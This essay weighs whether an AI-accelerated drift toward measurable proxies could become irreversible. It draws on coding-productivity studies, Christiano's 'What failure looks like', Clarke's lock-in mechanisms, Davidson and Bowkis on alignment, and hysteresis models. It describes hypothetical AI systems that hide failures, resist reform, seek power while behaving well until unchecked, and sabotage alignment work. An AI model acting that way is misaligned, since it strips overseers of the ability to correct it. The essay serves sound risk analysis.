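# Whether a slow drift toward measurable proxies would remain reversible

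## Proxies, targets and the idea of slow drift

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, police forces use reported crime as a proxy for safety, and investors use profit as a proxy for the value a company provides. Large organisations could hardly manage without proxies. Senior officials in an education ministry cannot observe a million pupils learning, and a score is much easier to pass up a hierarchy than a teacher's judgement of a child. When an institution attaches rewards or penalties to a set of proxies, they become targets, and the arrangement is called a target regime.

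Targets are supposed to change behaviour, but some of the new behaviour raises the number without advancing the goal, which is called gaming. For example, a police officer who talks a victim out of filing a report lowers reported crime without preventing any. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 article on British monetary policy, and economists named it Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces his original version, which says that a pattern that has held in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, goes back to *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropological paper on the auditing of British universities. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the failure as a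 matter of degree. People can use a metric to improve a system, but if they push it too far, further effort does nothing or does harm. A target may therefore work well for years before it goes wrong.

Proxy drift is the gradual movement of effort and resources toward proxies and away from the goals they stood for. It is much older than AI, but AI may make institutions better at raising their numbers. People who study the subject disagree about whether societies could still reverse the drift if that happened.

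### Evidence from programming

Software development is a convenient field to study because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. A programmer saves work in small bundles called commits, gathers commits into a pull request (a proposal to merge new code, which a colleague normally reviews), and then publishes a release that people can install. Commits, pull requests and releases are easy to count, but it is harder to measure whether the software is useful.

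Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what happened next. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the cumulative rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gains shrank at every step towards a finished product:

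| What the researchers counted | Level with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of the level without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also tracked four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found that the gain did not extend beyond releases. The number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users.

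Demirer and colleagues favour an explanation that doesn't involve gaming. People still have to review the code and manage the release, and their time has not multiplied. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI output and the human effort at the next stage at 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below one means that a shortage of either input holds back the result. In the standard formula for such a process, with equal weights on code *x* and human effort *h* (chosen only for illustration), an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of [(*x*⁻³ + *h*⁻³)/2]^(−1/3). If both inputs equal 1, output is 1. If *x* then grows without limit while *h* stays at 1, output rises only to about 1.26.

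A proxy can therefore diverge from its goal simply because it has become easy to produce. A manager who assumed that a 180% rise in commits meant a 180% rise in software would be badly wrong, even if every programmer were honest. The study provides weaker evidence about the goal itself. Demirer and colleagues can infer quality only from downloads and ratings, do not cover software that companies build for internal use, and cannot tell whether the new apps are poor or users have just not found them yet.

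*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that set an explicit target, which nobody had done in the previous study. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. This is close to a laboratory setting for Goodhart's law. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI accounts for between a factor of about 1.5 and the full 2.09, depending on how much of the rise common to all developers one attributes to the tools.

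He and colleagues then checked whether developers had gamed the measure. If developers had been padding the count, it should have jumped soon after the announcement, but it barely changed then and rose as each person started using the tools. If they had been splitting their work into smaller pieces, pull requests should have shrunk, but the median size rose from 35 to 61 lines. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes, a rough sign of bad code, fell slightly.

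So a rising proxy need not mean harm, even when management has made it a target and AI is doing much of the work. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are evidence against gaming but do not show what the added code is worth, and that reversals miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not cap what its engineers could spend on the tools.

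Code review at the company also changed, which the target did not measure. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review rose from roughly 19% to 84%. These changes may turn out to be harmless, but a manager watching only merged pull requests would have had no reason to ask whether they were. The researchers could ask because they had independent measures, which give evidence about the goal but which nobody is rewarded for raising.

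### Christiano's scenario

The best-known account of how proxy drift could end badly is *What failure looks like*, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published on the forum LessWrong in March 2019. Christiano argued against the stock picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and seizes power. The first of the essay's two halves, "You get what you measure", describes a slow, four-step failure that Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

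Christiano's argument begins with a difference between two kinds of goal. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work, and use more of those. Trial and error is of little help if they want to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, given the kind of society he hopes for, because no quick result shows whether they succeeded. They have to understand what they are doing and why it would turn out well. Christiano gives other pairs, such as reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and raising someone's stated satisfaction with life versus helping them live well. In each pair, the first goal is already easier to pursue.

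AI then widens the gap. Christiano describes machine learning as largely trying a huge number of strategies and keeping whichever score best, which works only where there is a score. The software figures partly fit this pattern, since the largest gains came in the quantities that are quickest to count. But they do not confirm it, because Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to scarce human time, while Christiano's claim is about what AI can be trained to do. Technical progress could also overturn this step of the argument more easily than the others, since nothing in principle prevents researchers from finding ways to train AI on goals that are hard to measure.

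In the third step, influence passes to the systems that pursue proxies. Human deliberation about the future now does much to steer society, but Christiano expects its influence to keep shrinking relative to that of reasoning refined by trial and error. People hand over more decisions because the results look good, and as they do, the proxies diverge from the goals they stand for. Companies increasingly raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police systems reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Legislation comes to consist of measures that seem to address problems, while the public becomes less able to perceive those problems. Advisers persuade investors who want to do some good with their money that they have done so.

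Police forces have already drifted some way toward measurable proxies without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, cites CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that affects officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime was down by 80%, but officers interviewed put the real fall at about 40%. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they deserve some caution. Even by the officers' estimate, crime fell substantially, so the proxy overstated a real improvement.

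The last step concerns correction, which means changing, replacing or dropping a proxy that no longer tracks its goal. Christiano grants that correction works at first, as people notice the trouble, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. In his account, however, the system eventually becomes too complicated for people to repair by unaided reasoning. They then give the repair work to AI as well, but that AI also needs a measurable objective, so the original problem recurs in the repair work itself. Eventually, the combined effect of millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal that reform would set back, works against large attempts at reform. A country that slows down on its own falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

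Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. For a while, people really would be getting richer. Many would vaguely sense that something was wrong, and there might be poorly aimed popular movements for reform. Well-informed people could argue in good faith that the purposes of the AI systems were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

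Christiano's scenario is based on two assumptions. He states the first, which is that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. The second is that AI runs a very large part of the economy. Clarke points out that Christiano leaves this implicit, though his essay, which describes AI running companies, policing and legislation, makes little sense without it. Clarke also suspects that the scenario could happen even if the first assumption were false.

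The slow drift described in the first half of the essay does not require an AI that seeks power. A system that lowers complaints to the police may have no goal beyond fewer complaints. Power-seeking AI appears in the second half, where systems that have learned to pursue influence for its own sake behave well until they no longer need to, and the result is a sudden breakdown. Drift and power-seeking are harder to separate in the claim that the drift becomes permanent, because systems that resist reform are already protecting their own position to some degree, and Christiano later wrote that power-seeking is the main way the problem would become locked in.

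That last step, in which correction goes from working to failing, is the least developed part of the essay. Christiano gives it three sentences, and Clarke fairly objects that the essay never makes clear why people could not stop the trend in time.

### Two views of where the drift leads

Few people in this debate deny that proxy drift happens or that AI could speed it up, but they disagree about whether people could undo it. Some see the drift as an ordinary problem of running anything large. An institution adopts a measure, people learn to game it, the damage becomes visible, and somebody changes the measure. For example, profit has always been a poor proxy for the good of society because it leaves out the harm from pollution, and governments responded, slowly and incompletely, with taxes and environmental law. People who hold this view can point out that Christiano accepts that such repairs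 work for a time, and can ask what would make them stop working. They also expect AI to help with the repairs by exposing bad measures sooner than human auditors would.

On the other view, the drift itself wears away the things that repair depends on. People have to understand the work well enough to see that the measure no longer tracks the goal, and they need independent measures to prove it. Those who want a change also need leverage, the power to make an institution change course through votes, work, money, law or withdrawal. Writers on "gradual disempowerment" also fear that people will lose this power. If all of these decline while AI takes over more of the work, the result is lock-in, a state that persists because there is no realistic way out. Clarke lists five mechanisms that could produce it, from short-term incentives to resistance by the AI systems themselves. Someone who holds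 this view can accept that societies have corrected many bad measures in the past. The people who made those repairs still understood their institutions and could force them to change, and the pessimist argues that people would lose that understanding and power.

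## The arguments for permanence and for recovery

Christiano did not explain why people would be unable to stop the drift in time. Clarke's post of September 2020 tries to, with five mechanisms that could operate together. Written out as premises, they make the following argument:

1. An organisation that uses AI to raise its short-term numbers gains on rivals that hold back. None of them can afford to stop alone, even if all of them would be better off stopping together.
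2. People who profit from the AI lobby against rules that would restrain it, which economists call regulatory capture.
3. The measured quantities keep rising, so well-informed people honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong.
4. Society comes to depend on the AI, and people stop learning the skills they would need to do its work.
5. The AI systems themselves work against reform, because reform would lower the scores they pursue.
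6. By the time people agree that they want their influence back, they can no longer take it.

In Clarke's account, competition, lobbying and honest disagreement only delay repair. All three already hold up reform today, but they can end. Rivals can sign an agreement, a scandal can defeat a lobby, and better evidence can settle an argument. Dependence and opposition would make the loss permanent, because even people who agreed on the problem would lack the means to fix it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post for a newsletter, also expected lock-in mainly because of dependence and opposition, though he thought the other mechanisms were still relevant.

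The delays still give the argument some support, because dependence grows while they last. If a country spent twenty years debating whether AI was running its courts well, many of the judges who had worked without it would have retired by the end.

Clarke illustrates dependence with electricity. Suppose researchers found that using it would eventually make the future worse than it could have been. People would look for ways to modify the grid and try to refute the research, but they would be unlikely to give up electricity, because doing so would destabilise society and make other dangers harder to handle. Societies could come to depend on AI in the same way. If most doctors, lawyers and managers were AI systems, societies would probably save money by closing most of the schools that train people for those jobs.

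The electricity example is weaker evidence for permanence than it seems, though, because people who depend on the grid can still correct it by modifying it. Critics of the permanence argument point to YouTube, which first recommended videos to maximise clicks and later changed the system to learn from human feedback, without anyone having to give up YouTube. Since dependence alone does not lock in a bad proxy, the permanence argument rests mostly on deskilling, which would leave nobody able to tell a good modification from a bad one.

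AI systems could oppose reform without planning to. If they are raising reported security, health statistics and national income, those figures will look excellent whatever the actual conditions, and few people will see a reason to object. How much further the opposition went would depend on how general the AI was. Clarke imagines a police system that has to minimise complaints by the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who keep quiet, but it would have no reason to run a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless. A more general system might divide its opponents, cut funding for research on alternatives or undermine the reform's leaders, which would amount to seeking power.

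### Three historical precedents

Clarke finds historical examples of the mechanisms in climate change, the spread of farming and the colonisation of New Zealand. The losses lasted in all three cases, but for different reasons, and not all of those reasons apply to proxies.

Climate change is good evidence that correction can be delayed for a long time, but poor evidence that a drift toward proxies would become locked in. Power companies that burned fossil fuels could outcompete those that did not. Scientists did not reach a consensus until the 1990s that human emissions were contributing to climate change, and five oil companies spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union in the decade from 2010. But the damage is permanent because of physics, as Clarke acknowledges, and a measured target leaves nothing quite like that behind. A government can abolish a crime statistic in a day, even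 if it cannot undo everything the police did to improve the figure.

Farming is a closer parallel. It arguably made life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, harder physical work and a poorer diet, although researchers dispute some of the evidence from skeletons. Farming communities still outgrew and displaced their neighbours. After some generations they could not go back, because hunting and gathering would not have fed so many people and they had probably lost some of the skills. An economy run by AI could become irreversible in the same way if it supported a standard of living that people could not maintain by themselves. But although farmers could not give up farming, they could still change their crops and methods. Whether a drift toward proxies remained reversible would depend on whether people could still make changes of that kind.

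New Zealand is the closest match to Christiano's story, and Shah thought it a surprisingly good one. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe gained by trading land for guns and metal tools, and the Musket Wars devastated tribes that had no guns, but the trade left the Māori as a whole worse off. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Early contact was mostly peaceful, and some 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements about land use, confiscated land under an act of 1863 and fought wars against the Māori. The loss became permanent because land and force had passed to people with aims of their own, who used both to defend what they had gained. A crime statistic has no aims and can't defend anything, so the comparison holds only if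 AI systems, or the people who profit from them, could gain power and defend it as the settlers did.

Clarke chose these cases because the mechanisms had taken effect in them, so they cannot show how often the mechanisms have no effect. He suggests that others look for cases where the mechanisms had no effect, and he calls his own evidence "far from decisive". But he expects the mechanisms to be stronger with AI, partly because farming and industry still needed human workers at most stages of production.

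### The case for recovery

Nobody has set out the opposing argument in quite the same way, but two online essays, from 2019 and 2025, supply most of its premises:

1. People notice when a method stops serving what they want, and they stop using it there.
2. Drift does its harm gradually, so people have time to study the problem before it is beyond repair.
3. The harm gives them a motive to act, and the motive grows with the harm.
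4. AI can help with the repair, so long as it is not sabotaging it.
5. AI that is somewhat misaligned, meaning that it pursues something a little different from what people want, does not stay that way, because people use it to build AI that is better aligned.
6. People therefore correct the drift before they lose the ability to.

The premise about noticing comes from *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (Grue_Slinky, 2019), a pseudonymous LessWrong post that raises three objections to Christiano and calls none of them decisive. The historical objection is that people tend to try a new method on everything, quickly find out where it fails, and stop using it there. Someone in 1950 could have worried that computers would make people forget about love, honour and justice, which nobody can compute. Since then, people have mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve.

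Grue_Slinky's main example is a diet. In the 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which finds the best mix of activities when the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) describes how he used it on himself in the early 1950s after his doctor told him to lose weight. He reasoned that dieters are always hungry, so he decided to maximise the feeling of fullness. As a proxy, he chose the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it. If *x* is the amount of a food, *w* its weight per unit and *h* the weight of the water in that unit, each food contributes (*w* − *h*)*x* to the total. The computer had to choose from more than 500 foods to maximise that total while meeting his nutritional needs on fewer than 1,500 calories a day.

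The first menu was odd but edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so every gallon counted in full. He decided that vinegar was not a food. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, and the next menu included two pounds of bran. When he capped the bran, he got two pounds of molasses instead. His wife Anne, who had been studying the menus, then put him on a diet she had devised herself, and he lost 22 pounds.

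Grue_Slinky rightly presents this as a case of people quickly noticing bad solutions, but it also shows patches failing. Each fix moved the error to another food, and the series ended only when Anne applied knowledge of food that the model lacked. The post omits that she took some good ideas from the computer's menus. Repair was easy because the errors were absurd and showed up by supper time, the two people could ignore the computer, and one of them could still cook.

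A reader made a similar point in the comments under the post. Early algorithms gave advice that people could ignore, so trying them carried almost no risk, whereas Christiano has in mind systems that act with some independence and make subtler mistakes. Another reader replied that history has no real precedent for an economy run mostly by AI, perhaps more than 90% of it. But if no precedent counts against the scenario, then precedents, including Clarke's, cannot do much to support it either.

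Grue_Slinky also asked why the drift was not already visible, given how widely machine learning was used by the end of the 2010s. Commenters answered that AI was still a small part of the economy, and that disputes over biased algorithms were an early sign, since nobody knew how to measure fairness. One pointed to social media. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that systems that maximise clicks push their users toward extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict.

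In a later experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

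This supports part of what Russell said. An engaging feed changed people's opinions, and removing it for seven weeks did not change them back. But Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties, so the users had not clearly become more extreme. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the experiment, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each group. And users were not locked into the change, since anyone could have stopped following the accounts.

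The third objection is that singling out measurability is arbitrary. Machine learning in 2019 also did badly when data were scarce or a task required understanding cause and effect, and a writer could build a disaster story around either weakness. In reply, a commenter predicted that progress would probably remove those weaknesses, while the gap between what people measure and what they mean seemed most likely to last. The commenter still expected AI to close that gap eventually.

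How much the gap matters depends partly on which measurements people can afford. In another exchange, a critic of Christiano pointed out that developers can train AI only on measurements cheap enough to repeat a huge number of times. They can judge a system already in use with checks that take much longer and, by one participant's estimate, cost thousands of times more. The critic expected AI not to game these checks, because it would never have trained on them. Christiano answered that developers try several strategies and keep whatever does well on the checks, so the checks also shape the AI. If he is right, an independent measure loses some of its value each time someone uses it to choose between systems.

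### Slow problems and half-aligned AI

The premises about time, motive and help from AI come from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), a set of rough notes that Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, wrote in a couple of days. He was responding to a paper that argues people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI trying to seize it.

Davidson compares gradual loss with a coup or an AI takeover. Once either of those is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and a powerful opponent will be pushing for it. People can watch a gradual loss start, understand it much better than anyone can today, and use powerful AI against it. If the loss threatened everyone, presidents and company heads would have as much reason to stop it as anybody else. Davidson also expects people to keep economic power through their ownership of capital. He concludes that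 researchers can put off most work on the problem.

Davidson also argues that slow drift requires AI that is misaligned enough to pursue the wrong things but not enough to seize power, and that stays in that range for years. He doubts that AI would stay there that long. During those years, people would set millions of AI systems, each far more capable than a human and thinking more than a hundred times as fast, to work on alignment. If the systems were aligned well enough to make some progress, their successors would be better aligned and would make more. If they made little progress, they might be sabotaging the work, and the danger would then be power-seeking AI rather than drift. Or they might care only about their reward. In that case they would not stop people from improving oversight, so Davidson thinks people would probably notice. He allows that AI might still stay in the middle range.

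Readers of Christiano's essay had debated this idea in its comments. One objected that somewhat misaligned AI may aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to work on alignment. People could rely on its results if they could check them, the reader argued, but if checking were that easy, supervising AI would not have been much of a problem.

Bowkis (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, develops this objection. Bowkis argues that much alignment research consists of tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. Training pressure would concentrate an AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The mistakes might not resemble human ones, and people might be unable to evaluate some of the AI's arguments. AIs trained on the same data would also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second AI's opinion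 would help less than a second person's. Bowkis concludes that people could end up with convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI were trying to deceive them. Nobody has tested this at the scale Davidson has in mind, nor has anyone tested Davidson's feedback loop. But if Bowkis is right, alignment research is itself hard to measure, and Christiano's worry about handing repair work to AI applies to it.

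Companies would also have to use a solution once they had it. A co-author of the paper Davidson was discussing replied that safe systems may perform much worse than unsafe ones. If so, competition would keep companies from adopting the solution, and the middle range could last as long as the competition did.

Davidson then tries to make the strongest case for the view he doubts. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their products. AI that is misaligned but does not seek power gives its users an edge over people who refuse it. The users come to believe things that excuse their behaviour, such as that AI systems deserve to pursue their own aims, or that nobody needs to care what happens in twenty years. They prefer AI that plays down the danger, and companies sell it to them. Rigorous studies expose the problem, but most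 people ignore them and take warnings as personal attacks. Those who do listen start fewer companies and control a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Governments fail to agree on a halt, partly because no country will let a rival's AI inspect its systems closely enough to check that it is keeping its promises. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to deploy AI that returns a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99% of the value to its own ends.

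People in this story can still see the problem and have even measured it, but they lack the will to act and a way to act together. Because leaders do not expect to die, they also lack the strong selfish motive that the recovery argument relies on. Davidson found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks it unlikely. He argues that cultures often change radically because an older generation dies, and in this future people would go on living. He also expects fewer people to hold power, which would make agreement easier. Even if he is right, an agreement among a few rulers would not necessarily restore anyone else's influence.

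Clarke had already questioned whether slow problems leave time to act. He argued that governments and companies would probably have done more about climate change if its effects had appeared faster. Slow harm may never shock people into acting together, but if change is very fast, there could be only one serious warning. Clarke is unsure where AI will fall. He leans towards thinking that faster is worse, because institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed, and he recommends describing the likely warning signs in advance so that people recognise them. The drift may also not be slow by a legislature's standards. Christiano, answering comments on his essay, said that the period in which people could still act might look quite brief to an onlooker.

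### Questions that evidence could answer

Much of this dispute concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. Other parts of it depend on facts about institutions that people can check, in past cases as well as present ones:

1. **Do people see that a proxy has failed?** Anne and George Dantzig saw it the same day. On the pessimistic view, the figures for a whole society could look their best when the drift was at its worst.
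2. **Can anyone measure the failure?** A vague sense that schools or courts are getting worse rarely wins an argument against rising numbers. Critics need independent measures, and they need them to stay independent after institutions start paying attention to them.
3. **Can anyone force a change?** Scientists had established the cause of global warming long before governments did much about it, and the people in Davidson's story ignore good studies. Evidence brings about a correction only if people with leverage want one, or if the people who want one can get leverage.
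4. **Does an alternative still exist?** Anne could cook, but the descendants of the first farmers could not return to foraging. An institution that wants to drop a proxy needs people who can do the work without it. It also needs the cost of switching to be bearable, which becomes less likely under increasing returns, when an option pays better the more people adopt it.

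## What it means for a change to be reversible

People who argue about whether proxy drift is reversible often have different things in mind. Suppose a city pays its police commanders bonuses for low reported crime, and officers start talking victims out of filing reports. Ten years later the city wants to put things right. It could mean any of four things by that:

1. Removing the pressure. The council stops paying the bonuses.
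2. Restoring the old state. Officers record crimes as they used to, and victims go back to reporting them.
3. Reaching a new state that is as good as the old one. Victims still avoid the police, but the city now surveys residents about crime every year and plans patrols around the answers.
4. Keeping the ability to correct later. The council leaves the bonuses alone for now, but it can still find out what they do and could still abolish them.

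A city can remove the pressure behind a change, restore the earlier state, or keep the ability to make corrections without managing the other two. The council can remove the pressure in an afternoon, while the officers' habits last for years. In the experiment on X, removing the pressure did not restore users' earlier opinions. The early farmers could not return to foraging but kept some ability to make corrections.

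The dispute over AI is mostly about whether people would still be able to correct a drift, but even a drift that they later correct does harm that can't be undone. For example, pupils whose school spent six years drilling them for a test can't get those years back, even if the school later changes how it teaches.

### Permanence and control

A change is permanent if people have lost something valuable and have no realistic way to regain it or something as good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly defines permanent human disempowerment as humanity losing both its influence over where civilisation goes and any realistic way to regain it, even if people remain alive and rich. Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people may still have the right to overrule the AI, something to replace it with, and institutions that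 can revise the arrangement. Recovery does not have to recreate today's institutions.

A means of restoration is realistic only if the people who would use it have the knowledge and power to do so, and would accept the sacrifices involved. Physical possibility is not enough, since almost any social arrangement would then count as reversible; a country could in principle give up electricity tomorrow. The remedy also has to work soon enough. *Critical transitions in the Amazon forest system* (2024) uses a similar standard when it warns that some shifts may be irreversible on "the time scales that matter to societies". Nobody can prove that no remedy will ever turn up, so a claim of permanence is always a judgement about the remedies people know of or can reasonably expect.

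Some losses are hard to reverse because they remove what recovery would need. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, describe cloud forests, where water from the clouds condenses on the trees. If loggers cut the trees down, this water stops arriving, and the ground can become too dry for a forest to grow back. A profession could be lost in the same way if only its present members can train new ones.

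Having the legal right to change something is also different from being able to change it. A minister may have formal authority over a hospital target, meaning that the law lets the minister abolish it. Effective control requires more. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they give four requirements:

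- The person or group can set goals and reset them later.
- They have a working control loop, which means that they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the parts they work through are sufficiently aligned with their own.

The minister might meet only the first requirement. All the information about the hospitals might come from managers whose pay depends on the target. The ministry might employ nobody who could run the hospitals another way, and the managers might quietly go on as before. The minister would then have the same formal authority as before but could achieve very little with it.

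Chin and colleagues add that control comes in degrees and that one group can lose it while another keeps it. They also argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI only has to disrupt the process. This makes the ability to make corrections hard to judge from outside. An authority that nobody has used for twenty years looks the same on paper whether or not it still works, and people may find out only when they try to use it.

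### The shallow-lake model

Some systems do not return to their earlier state when the pressure that changed them goes away, a property called hysteresis. *Kelp forests versus urchin barrens* (2024) gives a made-up example in which plants disappear once there are five grazing animals per square metre, but come back only when the number falls to one. At three per square metre, the area could have plants or be bare, depending on its history.

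The best-known real example is the shallow lake. Scheffer and colleagues describe lakes that start out clear, with plenty of underwater plants. As nutrients wash in, the water hardly changes at first, because the plants take up nutrients, hold down the mud and shelter the water fleas that eat algae. Past a certain nutrient level, the lake quickly turns murky and most of the plants vanish. It then stays murky because fish eat the unprotected water fleas and stir up the mud while they feed. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its plants in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They returned in the 1990s, after the phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they had disappeared.

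Scheffer and colleagues reduce this to one equation:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* − *bx* + *rx*ᵖ/(*x*ᵖ + *h*ᵖ)

*x* is the amount of nutrients held in floating algae, which make the water murky, and d*x*/d*t* is how fast that amount changes. Nutrients flow in from outside at the rate *a*, and the lake loses them at the rate *b* per unit of *x*, or *bx* in total. The last term is recycling, which adds nutrients faster as the lake gets murkier. Its maximum is *r*, and it reaches half of that when *x* equals *h*. The exponent *p* determines how sharply recycling rises as *x* passes *h*.

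Without recycling (*r* = 0), the murk, *x*, settles at *a*/*b*, where inflow equals loss. Halving the inflow then halves the murk, and returning the inflow to its earlier level restores the old state. Recycling can create two stable states for the same inflow, but only if the steepest slope of the recycling term with respect to *x* exceeds the loss rate, *b*. With *b*, *r* and *h* all equal to 1 and *p* equal to 8, the steepest slope is about 2.03, so the condition holds. With *p* equal to 2, it is about 0.65, and the lake responds smoothly despite the recycling.

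The table follows the lake with *p* = 8 as the inflow slowly rises and then slowly falls.

| Nutrient inflow *a* | Murkiness *x* while inflow rises | Murkiness *x* while inflow falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| 0.70 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

As the inflow increases, the murk rises nearly in proportion to it until *a* passes about 0.66. The clear state then ceases to exist, and *x* climbs from about 0.77 to 1.64 with no further increase in the inflow. Cutting the inflow back to 0.60 makes the lake slightly less murky. At 0.40, the lake is still about three times as murky as it was at the same inflow before the jump. It clears only when *a* drops below about 0.39, and *x* then falls from about 1.20 to 0.39.

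A murky lake can also become clear without a change in the inflow. When *a* is 0.5, the border between the two states lies at *x* = 1, so anything that briefly pushes the lake below 1 lets it clear by itself. Scheffer and colleagues report experiments in which people temporarily removed most of the fish from a lake, and the water became clear and stayed clear if nutrient levels were not too high. Hysteresis is therefore a weaker condition than permanence, because people may still have other ways to undo the effect when undoing the cause is not enough.

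The border also explains why a lake can look healthy while it is in danger. As *a* rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the clear lake's murkiness rises only from 0.50 to 0.71, but its distance from the border shrinks from 0.50 to 0.11, so a much smaller accident will push it across. Caribbean coral reefs seem to have become vulnerable in the same way. Fishing had removed most of the fish that ate algae, but when a hurricane smashed the reefs in 1981, sea urchins kept the algae down and the coral began to return. Then a disease killed most of the urchins, and algae covered the reefs. The reefs might have withstood the disease if the fish had still been there. Ecologists have looked for statistical early warnings of such shifts, but Scheffer and colleagues considered them hard to obtain.

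In the equation, a murky lake can stay murky even when nutrient inflow falls to zero. This happens if the loss rate *b* falls from 1 to below about 0.69 while everything else stays the same, because recycling alone then keeps the lake murky. People would have to raise *b* again or shock the lake to clear it, and if they could do neither, the change would be permanent.

### A fine at ten day-care centres

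The controlled experiment on people that comes closest to this is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres charged 1,400 shekels a month and closed at four in the afternoon. If parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

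The fine increased lateness. Late pickups in the six centres averaged 8.0 per centre per week before the fine, 16.4 while it was in force and 18.7 after it ended. In the four centres that never had a fine, the averages for the same periods were 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3. So removing the fine did not restore the old behaviour, at least within four weeks.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations and say that they cannot decide between the main ones from their data. One is that parents learned something from the fine. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have worried that the centre would do something drastic if they were late too often. They learned from the small fine that nothing worse was coming, and they still knew that after it ended. Another is that the fine changed a norm. Parents who had seen the waiting teacher as generous, and had tried not to take advantage of her,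 came to see her waiting as a service with a price, and they kept using it when the price fell to zero. A third explanation resembles the lake. If one child is already waiting, a second late parent adds almost nothing to the teacher's burden, so parents are more willing to be late when others are. There may be one stable pattern in which hardly anyone is late and another in which many are, and the fine may have moved the parents from the first to the second.

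None of the three makes the change permanent. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, but nobody in the experiment tried one, or tried asking parents to come on time. A day-care centre is also a poor model of proxy drift in one respect, because late pickups were almost exactly what the managers cared about, rather than a proxy for it.

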